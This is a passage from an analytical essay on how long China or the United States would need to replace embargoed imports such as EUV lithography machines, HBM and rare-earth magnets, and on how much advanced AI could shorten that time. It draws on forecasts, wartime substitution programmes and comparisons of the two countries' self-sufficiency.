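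The middle of the forecast for immersion DUV is about 12 years after October 2022, and an EUV date of 2038 is about 15 years after. Under the delay test, if the rest of the world grew at 3% a year, a leader that started with 60% of world output would keep its majority after a 12-year stall but lose it after a 15-year one.

The bank UBS sounds more optimistic. It thinks China could produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, though probably not EUV machines within ten. But UBS also compares China's current technology with ASML's in 2004, three years earlier than AI Futures Project does. If China were at that level in 2026 and moved at ASML's pace, it would reach the 7 nm milestone between 2037 and 2040. UBS may expect China to move much faster than ASML did, but more likely it has an easier milestone in mind, since China could make many immersion machines that aren't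 good enough for 7 nm chips.

### The machines reported in 2026

In July 2026, a month after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. Potkin (2026), writing for Reuters, identified the company as Aishengna, which has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% the next year, so Chinese production would rise from about 4% of ASML's in 2026 to about 12% in 2027.

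This doesn't refute the forecast, which already assumed that China had a 28 nm machine and would begin selling it around 2027. Potkin's source says the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Some critical parts still come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026), and delays at Chinese suppliers have slowed production.

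Starting production in 2026 is a little ahead of that schedule, which makes the earlier dates in the forecast slightly more likely. How chipmakers use the machines matters more. If SMIC used 20 of them for the most demanding layers of its 7 nm chips, the early 2030s would look like a likely date for China to be able to do without ASML, or even a late one. If it used them for layers that need less precision, they would free some ASML machines for advanced work but provide little evidence about that date.

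China's EUV machine is at a much earlier stage. In December 2025 Reuters reported a prototype that takes up nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light but has not made a working chip. American Affairs cites industry observers who have seen no independent proof that it produces even the light. It also reports a more hopeful account, that the team handed a prototype to the toolmaker SiCarrier in early 2025 and could make small numbers of chips below 5 nm by 2027. Large-scale commercial use would still be years away. The materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho thinks a single demonstration is possible but a machine for high-volume production is unlikely within a decade, according to The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026).

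In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed output of over 15 watts. It didn't switch the source on, and all the figures come from the company. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* suggests that Langdao measured the power at the plasma, before the mirrors that would collect the light and lose much of it. The company's other figures are consistent with this, because a 1,000-watt laser that converts 2% of its energy into EUV light gives 20 watts at the plasma. ASML's supplier Cymer delivered 11 watts after collection in 2012 and took about six more years to reach 125 to 150 watts. Langdao's source could help test mirrors and photoresists, but it is far from ready for a commercial machine.

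Chinese companies and local governments have reasons to exaggerate such progress. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that good news helps them win recognition and funding from Beijing. In late 2023, for example, an SMEE shareholder announced a 28 nm machine and then withdrew the claim. *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that SMEE's older machines have helped produce more than 10 million wafers. If that is true, SMEE has made real progress with chipmakers that used to avoid its products. But these machines don't use immersion lithography and can't make 7 nm chips.

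### How a full embargo would differ

China has had a lot of foreign help that a full embargo would stop. Its EUV prototype contains parts salvaged from old ASML machines and second-hand parts from ASML's suppliers, which the engineers bought through intermediary companies. People on the project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible to build without former ASML employees. SMIC's joint chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had worked at TSMC and Samsung and brought other engineers with him. An embargo couldn't remove the knowledge these people already have, but it could make it harder to recruit others like them.

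Chinese AI developers still prefer Nvidia's AI chips when they can get them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but failed to complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Under a full embargo, DeepSeek would have had to keep trying with Huawei's chips.

That last point also suggests that China's experience could overstate how long replacement takes. While fabs could buy ASML machines, they had little reason to risk their production on Chinese ones, and toolmakers can't improve a machine much without a fab that uses it. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab. A full embargo would force fabs to use domestic machines immediately, although they would make fewer good chips while the machines improved.

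China also lacked advanced AI for most of this period. AI coding tools can already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, but they arrived only recently, and a leading country in the middle of an AI-driven boom would have far more capable systems. China's record is therefore mainly evidence of what a rich and determined state can do with human engineers and some foreign supplies.

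### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

China's shortage of AI chips is good evidence that the controls slowed it down. Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, which the controls restrict, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. CSIS notes that China made its 7 nm chips with ASML machines stockpiled before restrictions took effect, so they don't prove it can do without foreign tools.

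American Affairs argues that the controls backfired by giving Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. After losing American equipment, YMTC and CXMT had to work with AMEC and Naura, whose engineers gained years of production experience. It predicts that by 2028 any new Chinese fab could run with half its tools made in China, which would have been inconceivable in 2022. It concludes that Washington can slow Chinese toolmaking only by relaxing the controls.

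SMEE's history supports part of this argument. Although the Chinese state had backed lithography for 20 years before the 2022 rules, SMEE never sold an immersion machine, so state funding achieved little without willing customers. But American Affairs goes too far in saying that the strategy of cutting off chokepoints has failed, because lithography and HBM still limit Chinese output. Relaxing the controls might slow Chinese toolmakers, but it would also give China's AI developers more computing power in the meantime.

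The controls could easily have had both effects. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Kwang and Lee that the controls slowed China's most advanced work in the short term, but that Beijing can keep funding the industry without worrying about returns. Because of the controls, China may have fewer AI chips today but need less time to replace foreign tools if a full embargo came in the 2030s.

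A coalition that starts with partial controls gives its target time to prepare. China has been building replacements while many imports continued, much as Davidson imagines a leader doing by decoupling gradually. The United States has had much less reason to replace Dutch lithography machines or Korean memory, so it might be less prepared than China for a sudden embargo in those areas, despite its lead in AI.

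## How much advanced AI could shorten replacement

China has been trying to build lithography machines since 2002, and for most of that time it had only human engineers. A leading country in the middle of an AI boom could put millions of digital engineers on the same problem. They might cut a ten-year replacement programme to three or four years. Cutting it to months would be much harder, because much of the time is spent waiting for experiments, buildings and test wafers.

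### Where the years go

Replacing an import involves five kinds of work, and AI would help with some much more than others.

| Work | What AI labour could speed up | What still takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Software, drawings, simulation | Measuring materials that simulations describe badly |
| Experiments | Choosing tests, running labs at night, reading results | Reactions, exposures and wear tests |
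| Building the suppliers | Planning, designing parts and tools | Construction, polishing mirrors, growing crystals |
| Learning to run at high yield | Tracing defects to their causes | Passing wafers through the fab |
| Scaling up | Scheduling, directing workers and robots | Making and installing each new machine |

Suppose a programme would take ten years without advanced AI, with 40% of the time spent on design and analysis and 60% on physical work. If AI makes the thinking *a* times as fast and the physical work *b* times as fast, the replacement time in years is

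$$R = \frac{4}{a} + \frac{6}{b}$$

The last column below applies the delay test to a leader that starts with 60% of world output. The leader keeps its majority only if the rest of the world's output takes longer to double than the time shown.

| Speed of thinking | Speed of physical work | Replacement time | Doubling time needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 10 years | 17.1 years |
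| 10 times | Unchanged | 6.4 years | 10.9 years |
| Instant | Unchanged | 6 years | 10.3 years |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 10 times | 6 times | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |

Once thinking is ten times as fast, making it instant saves only another five months, while halving the time spent on physical work saves three years. The 40:60 split between thinking and physical work is only an illustration. In a real programme the two alternate, because engineers have to revise the design when a test fails.

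### Faster design

Chip design is almost entirely intellectual work, so it should benefit early. *Design Conductor* (2026) estimates that a new leading-edge design costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. It describes an AI agent that, without human help, designed a basic processor that can run Linux. An improved version of the agent, presented in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), took 80 hours to design a chip that runs AI models. Both chips are probably much simpler than a leading AI processor. If an error turns up only after manufacture, the chip also needs new masks and has to be manufactured again, and faster design doesn't shorten either step.

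A commercial example is Jalapeño, an AI chip that OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom and unveiled in June 2026. OpenAI reports that it took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the fab. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives the usual time as two to three years, so this was about three to four times as fast. AI was only part of the reason. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Jalapeño is the first AI chip from OpenAI and Broadcom*, OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between software and hardware teams. TSMC reportedly makes the chip, so a country without access to TSMC would have gained a design it couldn't manufacture.

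AI also speeds up computational lithography, the calculation of how to distort the pattern on a mask so that the right pattern ends up on the wafer. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, made this calculation 57 times as fast for EUV designs. Most of the gain came from moving the work to GPUs, which made it 34 times as fast. An AI model that predicted a good starting mask halved the number of correction rounds and made the calculation another 1.7 times as fast.

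The same team explains that earlier attempts gained so little because simulating the light takes about half the computing time. As on Clancy's assembly line, making that half instant would only double the overall speed.

Most of the team works for Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, but they checked their masks on real wafers at the Belgian research institute Imec. They spent some of the saved time on a more careful calculation, which was still 24 times as fast as before and widened the range of focus from 59 nm to 80 nm within which the patterns were acceptable. A fab could use that extra tolerance to get more working chips from its existing machines, but it would still need an EUV machine to print them.

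### Fewer experiments, and quicker ones

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies and found that these systems typically needed a sixth as many experiments to reach a given result. If that applied to all the physical work in the ten-year programme, it would take 1.4 years (last row of the table above).

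It almost certainly doesn't, because most of the studies compared the algorithm with choosing experiments at random, which no competent engineer does. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, the algorithm needed ten trials and human experts needed 13 or 14. A harder test, with ten variables, compared the algorithm with 50 expert chemists. The chemists did better in the first five experiments, but the algorithm overtook them by the 15th, and its best recipe was one that none of them had found. The algorithm's advantage tends to grow with the number of variables, which is encouraging for materials like photoresist, where engineers must adjust many ingredients and settings together.

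Robots can also run experiments faster. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as doing them by hand. The gain was smaller in a protein-engineering project the review also describes, which took six months with AI, including shipping delays, compared with the usual 6 to 12 months. The project's researchers thought better planning could cut this to two months and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

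A government in a hurry could remove many of those delays by putting everything in one place. Carnegie Mellon University already has a robotic laboratory with more than 80 major instruments (*The convergent laboratory*, 2026). But a laboratory discovery typically takes 10 to 20 years to become a commercial product (*AI4X Roadmap*, 2025).

Chipmaking experiments can be especially slow, since a chip may spend six months in the fab before it is finished. If engineers need ten full rounds and each depends on the results of the last, the work takes five years, however many fabs they have. If AI chose better experiments and learned enough from each round to need only four, the work would take two years. Engineers can also test many steps without finishing the chip, so five years is pessimistic.

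### Learning by doing

Forethought argues that AI could greatly speed up the rest of the work. It estimates that putting very capable AI in charge of existing factories and machines could raise their productivity two to four times. Even before robots take over, AI could perhaps raise physical output tenfold by guiding human workers, running companies better and moving office workers into manual jobs. These are rough guesses, based partly on the gap between average and top workers and firms, but they make it plausible that suppliers could expand much faster than now.

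Costs would also fall as producers gained experience. In the studies Forethought collects, hardware costs halve with every 1 to 2.5 doublings of production. Suppose a leader's first domestic chips cost 100 times as much as imported ones, and explosive growth requires that they cost at most 16 times as much, the limit in the earlier example where chips were 5% of new capital. The cost would have to halve 2.6 times, so production would have to grow between 6-fold and nearly 100-fold. A country starting with a pilot line could achieve that increase fairly quickly, provided it could build more lines. But costs fall this way only once the product works, and getting the first EUV machine to work is a large part of the problem.

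Much of the knowledge needed for that isn't written down. AI Futures Project cites a 2021 survey of seven chip-industry experts, who considered skilled people China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as money, blueprints and access to inspection equipment combined. The sample is tiny, and the experts answered before AI agents could do much engineering. But an AI that had read every paper on EUV would still have to discover for itself why a particular coating peels or a valve sticks. Once one copy had learned this, every copy could use it, whereas human engineers take years to pass on their experience, and some of it is lost when they retire.

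Test equipment may be scarcer than talent. Engineers need to test a new lithography machine in a working fab with good tools for every other step. Otherwise, they can't easily tell whether the new machine or something else ruined a wafer. The United States would have an advantage over China here because it makes many of the best etching and inspection tools. Forethought accepts that some technologies might not advance quickly until the economy has built more equipment for experiments.

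Construction time also limits the speedup. According to Forethought, factories normally take one to two years to build, though ambitious projects have taken less than a year. Building one in weeks would probably require new technology. Some factories in a supply chain must make tools for others before those can be built, so construction times accumulate even at a year per factory. Halving the physical time therefore seems realistic with fewer experiments and work around the clock. Cutting it to a sixth would require nearly every supplier to succeed on the first or second attempt.

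### What wartime programmes achieved

Japan's conquest of South-East Asia in early 1942 cut the United States off from about 90% of its natural rubber supply. The country had roughly a million tons in stock and used about 600,000 a year. It made 231 tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber in 1941, but by 1945 it was making about 70,000 tons a month in some 50 government-financed plants. Rival companies shared their patents and agreed on a single recipe within months. The government also rationed petrol, largely to save tyres.

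When Britain blockaded Germany in 1914, Germany lost its imports of Chilean nitrate, which it needed for explosives and fertiliser. The chemical company BASF had opened the first plant for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air a year earlier. It began building a much larger one at Leuna in May 1916 and produced the first ammonia there less than a year later. Farmers were still short of fertiliser because the army had priority for the nitrogen.

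In the 1930s Germany prepared for another cut-off by making fuel from coal. By early 1944 its plants could produce about 6 million tonnes a year, including most of the air force's petrol, but this fuel cost several times as much as imported fuel.

| Programme | First industrial plant | Start of rapid expansion | Output reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber | 1937, in Germany | 1942 | About 70,000 tons a month in 1945 |
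| German synthetic nitrogen | 1913 | 1914 | Around 100,000 tonnes a year by 1918 |
| German synthetic fuel | 1927 | 1936 | About 6 million tonnes a year in early 1944 |

These programmes show how fast a government can expand an industry when it guarantees demand, pays for the plants and makes competitors cooperate. A leader under embargo could do all of that with better engineering tools than anyone had in 1942.

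But the chemistry was largely known before the expansion began, and both countries could make their own pressure vessels, pumps and pipes. Defects also matter less in rubber than in chips, because mediocre rubber makes a tyre wear out sooner, while one badly aligned layer can stop a processor from working at all. Rubber is therefore a good guide to how quickly a leader could replace Chinese gallium or refined rare earths, but a poor guide to how quickly it could replace EUV lithography.

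BASF's work before it opened its first ammonia plant is more like the lithography problem. Fritz Haber demonstrated the process in a laboratory in 1909, and BASF needed four more years to make it work on an industrial scale. Its chemists had tested about 2,500 catalysts by early 1912. *The convergent laboratory* describes a team that tested 30 catalysts for a different reaction in two hours. At that pace, testing 2,500 would take a week. BASF's other big problem was that hydrogen weakened the steel reactors until they burst, after about 80 hours of operation. An AI might have suggested the solution, a soft-iron lining, much sooner, but somebody would still have had to build the reactor and run it to see whether the lining worked.

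### Doing without the missing item

A leader might avoid some of this work by accepting a worse substitute, most simply a larger number of older chips. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, has a little under a third of the H100's rated speed for typical AI calculations, so replacing one H100 takes about 3.2 A100s and 1.8 times as much electricity. An economy with enough power plants could tolerate the extra electricity use, and 7 nm chips have been in mass production for years. But the two chips are about the same size, so the A100s also need about three times as much silicon. A leader that had lost EUV would need many more immersion DUV machines, which the United States doesn't make either.

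xLight's particle-accelerator light source would occupy about 100 by 50 metres outside the fab, according to Jacobs, in *Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*. xLight claims that it would use far less energy than existing sources and let each machine process 30% to 40% more wafers. The US government has finalised a $150 million award for a prototype (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*), and in June 2026 the company was raising another $350 million, as Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*, reported. It hopes to produce its first wafers by 2028.

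A Taiwanese news report by 陳, *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*, puts the theoretical output of xLight's accelerator at about 5 kilowatts, which as many as 20 machines could share. With 20 machines, each would get 250 watts, compared with 600 watts from ASML's current sources (Jacobs, in *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts*). The promised gain in speed would seem to require fewer machines per accelerator or a more powerful accelerator. More importantly for an embargo, the light source accounts for only about 15% of the cost of an EUV machine's materials. xLight could end US dependence on the German laser, but the country would still need ASML's machines and their German mirrors.

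Substrate's X-ray machine, which contains a small accelerator, would avoid the need for ASML. The company plans to run its own fabs instead of selling the machines. *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?* (Howells, 2026) reports that Substrate claims to have printed 12 nm features in a single exposure. Substrate also claims its tool costs about $50 million, a tenth of the price of ASML's newest machine, according to the Taiwanese report *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一* (莊). The same report explains that Substrate has to invent new photoresists, masks and optics, because those for EUV don't work with X-rays, and that stray X-rays can damage transistors. Substrate has published no figures for energy use or wafers per hour. Experts cited in the Taiwanese report expect volume production to take at least five more years, and Howells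 thinks it could take a decade or more. If Substrate succeeded, it would remove the most important chokepoint for the United States, but a leader couldn't plan on that.

Motors without rare earths are much closer to a working solution. BMW and Renault have sold electric cars whose motors use electromagnets, which draw some extra current. Ferrite magnets, made mostly from iron oxide, are cheap and widely available but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as the best rare-earth magnets. A leader short of rare-earth magnets could save them for robots and use the other motors in cars, pumps and fans. Weight matters more in a robot arm because a heavier motor in the wrist needs stronger motors in the elbow and shoulder to lift it.

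## How self-sufficient the United States and China are

The time a leader would need to replace its imports depends on what it can already make. The United States leads in AI and chip design but imports many of the machines and parts that go into new factories. China makes most of these itself but is short of advanced chips. Neither country could grow explosively without trade today, though China could cover more of the supply chain alone.

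### Three measures of self-sufficiency

The simplest measure of self-sufficiency is the share of its own needs that a country produces. The United States is fairly self-sufficient by this measure. Imports make up about 35% of the goods it consumes, according to McKinsey Global Institute's *Ramping up manufacturing in America?*, so it produces about two thirds itself.

A more generous measure counts everything the country could make regardless of cost. American factories produce hardly any of several vitamins, for example, but the country's $1 trillion chemical industry could surely learn to make them. For chipmaking equipment, current capacity instead overstates self-sufficiency. For years the United States could not make an EUV machine at any price, even though it looks almost half self-sufficient in chipmaking equipment, with the capacity to make about $15 billion a year and imports of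 about $20 billion.

A leader would also have to expand production quickly, which is a much harder test. McKinsey Global Institute calculates a "ramp-up factor" for about 5,000 products, which is the capacity the United States would need to replace its direct imports, divided by the capacity it has. Suppose the factor for some product is *m* today, and use of the product grows as fast as the economy, at a rate *g*. To be self-sufficient after *t* years, the country must expand its capacity each year by

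$$m^{1/t}(1+g)-1$$

The table shows the result for a five-year programme. The factors for laptops and AI servers are minimums.

| Product | Ramp-up factor | Yearly expansion if the economy grows 30% a year | Yearly expansion if the economy doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average manufactured good | 1.3 | 37% | 111% |
| Chipmaking equipment | 2.3 | 54% | 136% |
| Laptops | 5 | 79% | 176% |
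| AI servers | 10 | 106% | 217% |

American chip production grew by about 30% between 2022 and the end of 2025, or 9% a year, even with large subsidies and an AI boom. The lowest growth rate in the table is four times as high. The factors also make American electronics look more self-sufficient than it is, because a server that an American factory assembles from foreign chips counts as American.

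Existing factories could not fill the gap in the meantime. McKinsey Global Institute estimates that running them at their busiest rates of the past decade would add $660 billion of output, mostly vehicles, metals, wood products and chemicals. It would add only $44 billion of electronics, about 5% of the country's electronics imports. Running plants around the clock, as in Binder's emergency case, would add more output, but it would not produce ten times as many servers.

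### The layers compared

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* scores eight layers of the AI economy, mainly by market share. It finds that China dominates raw materials and connected devices and leads in energy. China's rivals dominate chips, cloud computing and digital services, and have a slight edge in network equipment. The two sides are level in AI models.

Those rivals are a bloc that Rhodium calls the G7+, which includes the United States, the rest of the G7, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. Rhodium treats them as one because even American strengths depend on partners, so the score is of little use for judging how self-sufficient the United States would be if its partners joined an embargo against it. In judging AI models, Rhodium gives China credit for how widely people use its free models. Capability probably matters more for explosive growth, and Chinese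 models have trailed American ones by 3 to 14 months since 2023.

The table below separates the United States from its allies. Most of the figures come from Rhodium Group. The battery and solar shares are IEA estimates from 2025 and 2022 respectively, and the transformer figure is a 2025 estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Entries without figures are rough judgements.

| Layer | United States | China | What allies add to the American side |
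|---|---|---|---|
| AI models and chip design | Leads in both | Models 3 to 14 months behind; relies on American design software | Little that is essential |
| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC and Intel plants in Arizona | 7 nm, with less than a tenth of TSMC's capacity below 7 nm | Most of the world's output |
| HBM and packaging | Micron has 15% of the HBM market but makes most of its memory in Asia; Intel has a packaging plant | HBM about two generations behind; its own packaging plants | The other 85% of HBM and most advanced packaging |
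| Older chips | Strong in some car and industrial chips | 40% of world production | European, Japanese and Taiwanese producers |
| Transformers and turbines | Makes large gas turbines; imports about 80% of its power transformers | Largest maker of transformers; behind in large gas turbines | Both, from Japan, South Korea and Germany |
| Batteries and solar panels | Assembles both, often from foreign cells and materials | Over three quarters of batteries; over 80% of every stage of solar production | South Korean and Japanese batteries |
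| Machine tools | Imports many of its advanced machines | Largest producer; imports many of the most precise machines | The most precise machines, from Japan, South Korea and Germany |
| Robot motors and gears | Few large producers | About 63% of the humanoid robot supply chain | Japanese and European parts, at higher prices |
| Refined minerals | A few plants | Largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals | Some refining in Australia, Canada and Japan |

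Rhodium concludes that China is the only country with a credible path to making nearly everything itself. That seems right for the long run, but China would need its own lithography and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), areas where it still depends on foreign machines or lags badly.

### American chip plants

The United States is gaining leading-edge fabs, mostly in Phoenix, where TSMC plans to spend $265 billion. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in the plan. Only one of the 12 was making chips by December 2026.

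| Plant | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab (4 nm) | In operation | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab (3 nm) | Installing machines | From the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab (2 nm and better) | Machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation began by July 2026 | No date announced |
| Fifth fab | Construction began on 4 December 2026 | No date announced |
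| First packaging plant | Early construction | Reportedly by 2028 |

Most of these dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), which relays TSMC's announcements. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) covers the machine deliveries and the status of the fourth fab. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*, gives the start date for the second fab, which is slightly earlier than TSMC had planned. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives the packaging date.

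The first fab's yields match those of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. If so, TSMC transferred its experience more successfully than the World Economic Forum article suggested. The fab's process is not the newest, but it is far from obsolete. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports that its family of processes accounted for a third of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while 2 nm accounted for 3%.

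Customers' chip counts make TSMC's Arizona output sound larger than it is. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, and AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there, according to tradingcenter.it's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). Many of Apple's chips are small, and hundreds can fit on a wafer that would hold only about 60 large AI dies. TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, so the American share of its capacity will rise slowly.

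Intel, the only American company with leading-edge fabs, began volume production on its newest process in Arizona in late 2025. It has postponed its planned fabs in Ohio to 2030 or later. Samsung agreed in 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla at a fab in Taylor, Texas, that was still under construction. At the end of 2025, Micron expected a new memory fab in Idaho to produce its first wafers in mid-2027.

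AI processors from TSMC's Arizona fab still have to go to Taiwan, where TSMC joins them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is expanding its packaging mainly in Chiayi county, which is becoming one of the world's largest packaging centres. Intel's plant in New Mexico can do similar work, but TSMC's customers would have to redesign their modules for Intel's methods, and the United States would still be short of HBM.

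The effect of an embargo would therefore depend heavily on when it began. A fab can't make chips until its lithography machines are installed. If foreign suppliers stopped selling in mid-2027, TSMC's second fab might have most of its equipment, but the third would be empty. If they stopped three years later, the United States might have several times as much leading-edge capacity to rely on while it looked for substitutes.

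### What independence would cost

McKinsey Global Institute estimates that it would cost roughly $2 trillion to build the plants needed to make America's most exposed imports at home. It calls an import exposed if it meets at least two of three criteria: the product is critical, it comes from three or fewer economies, and it comes mostly from geopolitically distant countries. About $500 billion would go to factories for the products themselves, another $500 billion to plants for the exposed components inside them, such as the chips in a smartphone, and $1 trillion to plants for all the other components and materials.

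The factories' total cost is about 6% of one year's American GDP, and more than half the value of the buildings and equipment that American manufacturers own. The country could afford this, given that McKinsey Global Institute expects it to spend about $3 trillion on data centres between 2025 and 2030. Even if the estimated cost of the factories were too low by half, a leading country growing at 30% a year could pay for them out of a few months' growth.

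However, the $2 trillion estimate doesn't match any of the three embargo cases. If every country refused to trade with the United States, the estimate would be too low, because the country would lose all $3 trillion of its yearly manufactured imports, and only about a quarter of those are exposed. If only China refused, the estimate would be too high, because the exposed goods include medicines from Ireland and chips from Taiwan. The estimate also leaves out mines, power plants and transport, and it covers only today's demand.

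In a 2021 estimate that covered only chips, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that self-sufficient supply chains in every major region would need at least $1 trillion of extra investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The AI boom has made the investment figure obsolete, since TSMC's Arizona plan alone is now worth a quarter of it. In the simplified model of chip costs, with chips at 5% of new capital, a 65% price increase would lower growth only from 60% to 58% a year.

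An embargo on chips could slow a leader even if it had the money to build every missing plant, because plants take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in mid-2020 and began volume production there more than four years later, with every foreign supplier helping. A leader under embargo would first have to develop some of the equipment itself.

### What China makes and what it imports

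China produces nearly half of the world's manufactured goods, about four times as much as the United States, according to McKinsey Global Institute. The gap is smaller when measured by value added, which excludes the parts and materials that factories buy, but China is still well ahead. It also makes about 12 times as much steel as the United States.

China also has spare generating capacity. It has recently added about 100 gigawatts of coal plants a year, and most of them run less than half the time. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the projection for the United States. Huawei's systems need about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so 280 gigawatts of them would do only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia's. That would still match the total computing power Rhodium expects in the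 United States, if China could make the chips.

A Chinese robotics engineer can often get a new motor, sensor or gear from a supplier in the same city. In 2024, Chinese companies supplied a majority of the industrial robots installed in China for the first time. They are also mastering parts that are harder to make. Green Harmonic, a company in Suzhou, makes the compact gears that move robot joints and sells them for about 30% less than its foreign competitors do, reportedly at the same quality.

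China's weakness outside chips is raw materials. It imports around 70% of its oil, 40% of its natural gas and 80% of its iron ore and soybeans, while the United States exports more energy than it imports and has plenty of farmland. On the second measure of self-sufficiency, China does much better. It can turn its enormous coal deposits into fuel and chemicals, though at a high cost, and it can replace some oil with electricity. It grows nearly all its own rice and wheat. Most of the soybeans feed animals, so losing them would mean less meat rather than famine. Steelmakers could use more scrap and lower-grade domestic ore.

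Rhodium thinks China's reliance on foreign customers is another weakness, because its home market can't absorb everything its factories make. That would change if China were growing explosively, because it would need all its industrial capacity to build robots, power plants and more factories, and could draw on its unused plants. Not all of them would be useful, since a phone factory can't easily make transformers.

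### Which shortages would come first

Advanced chips would matter first for either country. Few robots would be available at the start of a growth explosion, so most of the extra output would come from digital workers, and no other good could replace the chips they run on.

If the whole world stopped trading with the United States, a shortage of electrical transformers might hardly be noticeable for the first year or two, because the country would have few new chips to power. The shortage would become noticeable once the country found a way to make more chips. If only China stopped trading with the United States, chips would keep arriving from Taiwan, and a shortage of electrical equipment could limit growth much earlier. The United States imports most of its foreign transformers from countries other than China, which would ease that shortage.

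The goods used to build factories would matter more later, when the leader needed to make millions of robots and machines. China could probably shift to Binder's machinery-heavy mix of industries sooner than the United States, because its current mix is closer. Older chips would also become more important, because a humanoid robot may contain around 1,000 of them. Rhodium expects China to have half of the world's capacity to make these chips by 2030.

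China's larger scale alone would give it only a temporary advantage. If American manufacturing doubled every year, it would reach China's present output in two years, and at 30% annual growth it would take a little over five. But the United States would need machine tools to expand that fast, and it would need many of the same tools to make parts for lithography machines. A weakness in machine tools would therefore slow the later stage and also lengthen the replacement time for chips.

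China has the harder start because it has much less computing power than the United States. If it did take the lead, it would presumably have solved most of its chip problem already, and would have the factories it needed for the next stage when an embargo began. Its main limit might then be iron ore and other raw materials, since a steel industry that doubled every year would soon need more than domestic mines and scrap could supply.

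### What allies change

If its allies kept trading with it, the United States would have access to nearly everything in the chip supply chain, and to Japanese and South Korean lathes. McKinsey Global Institute finds that only these two countries export as many advanced metal lathes as the United States imports. It also finds that for about 75% of America's exposed imports, European countries together export as much as the United States buys from abroad, compared with about 65% for China. But Europe could not replace China's laptops and smartphones, and many European products contain Chinese materials.

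Morgan Stanley estimates that Tesla's Optimus robot would cost $131,000 without Chinese parts, compared with $46,000 with them. That increase would probably not end explosive growth, which still occurred in Binder's model when robot and computing costs rose tenfold. But Morgan Stanley assumes that companies outside China can supply the parts. If US allies also stopped selling them, American manufacturers would have to create much of the robot parts industry themselves.

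Minerals would remain the largest gap, and experts disagree about how fast the allies could close it. Jigar Shah, a former head of the US Energy Department's loan programme, told the energy news company Latitude Media that anybody with a four-year head start could easily diversify rare earth supplies. His co-host Katherine Hamilton had just spoken to a motor company that expected the necessary infrastructure to take a couple of decades. The IEA's average for rare earth mines outside China is about eight years, but that assumes ordinary permitting and financing, which a government facing a cut-off could speed up.

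Allies help the United States more with its current needs than they would with its needs during explosive growth. Japanese and South Korean companies are already expanding their production of grid equipment and generators, but only at an ordinary market pace. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says that developing a new process, building the fabs and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years. An economy growing at 30% a year would be more than six times as large after seven years.

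## What each side could withhold

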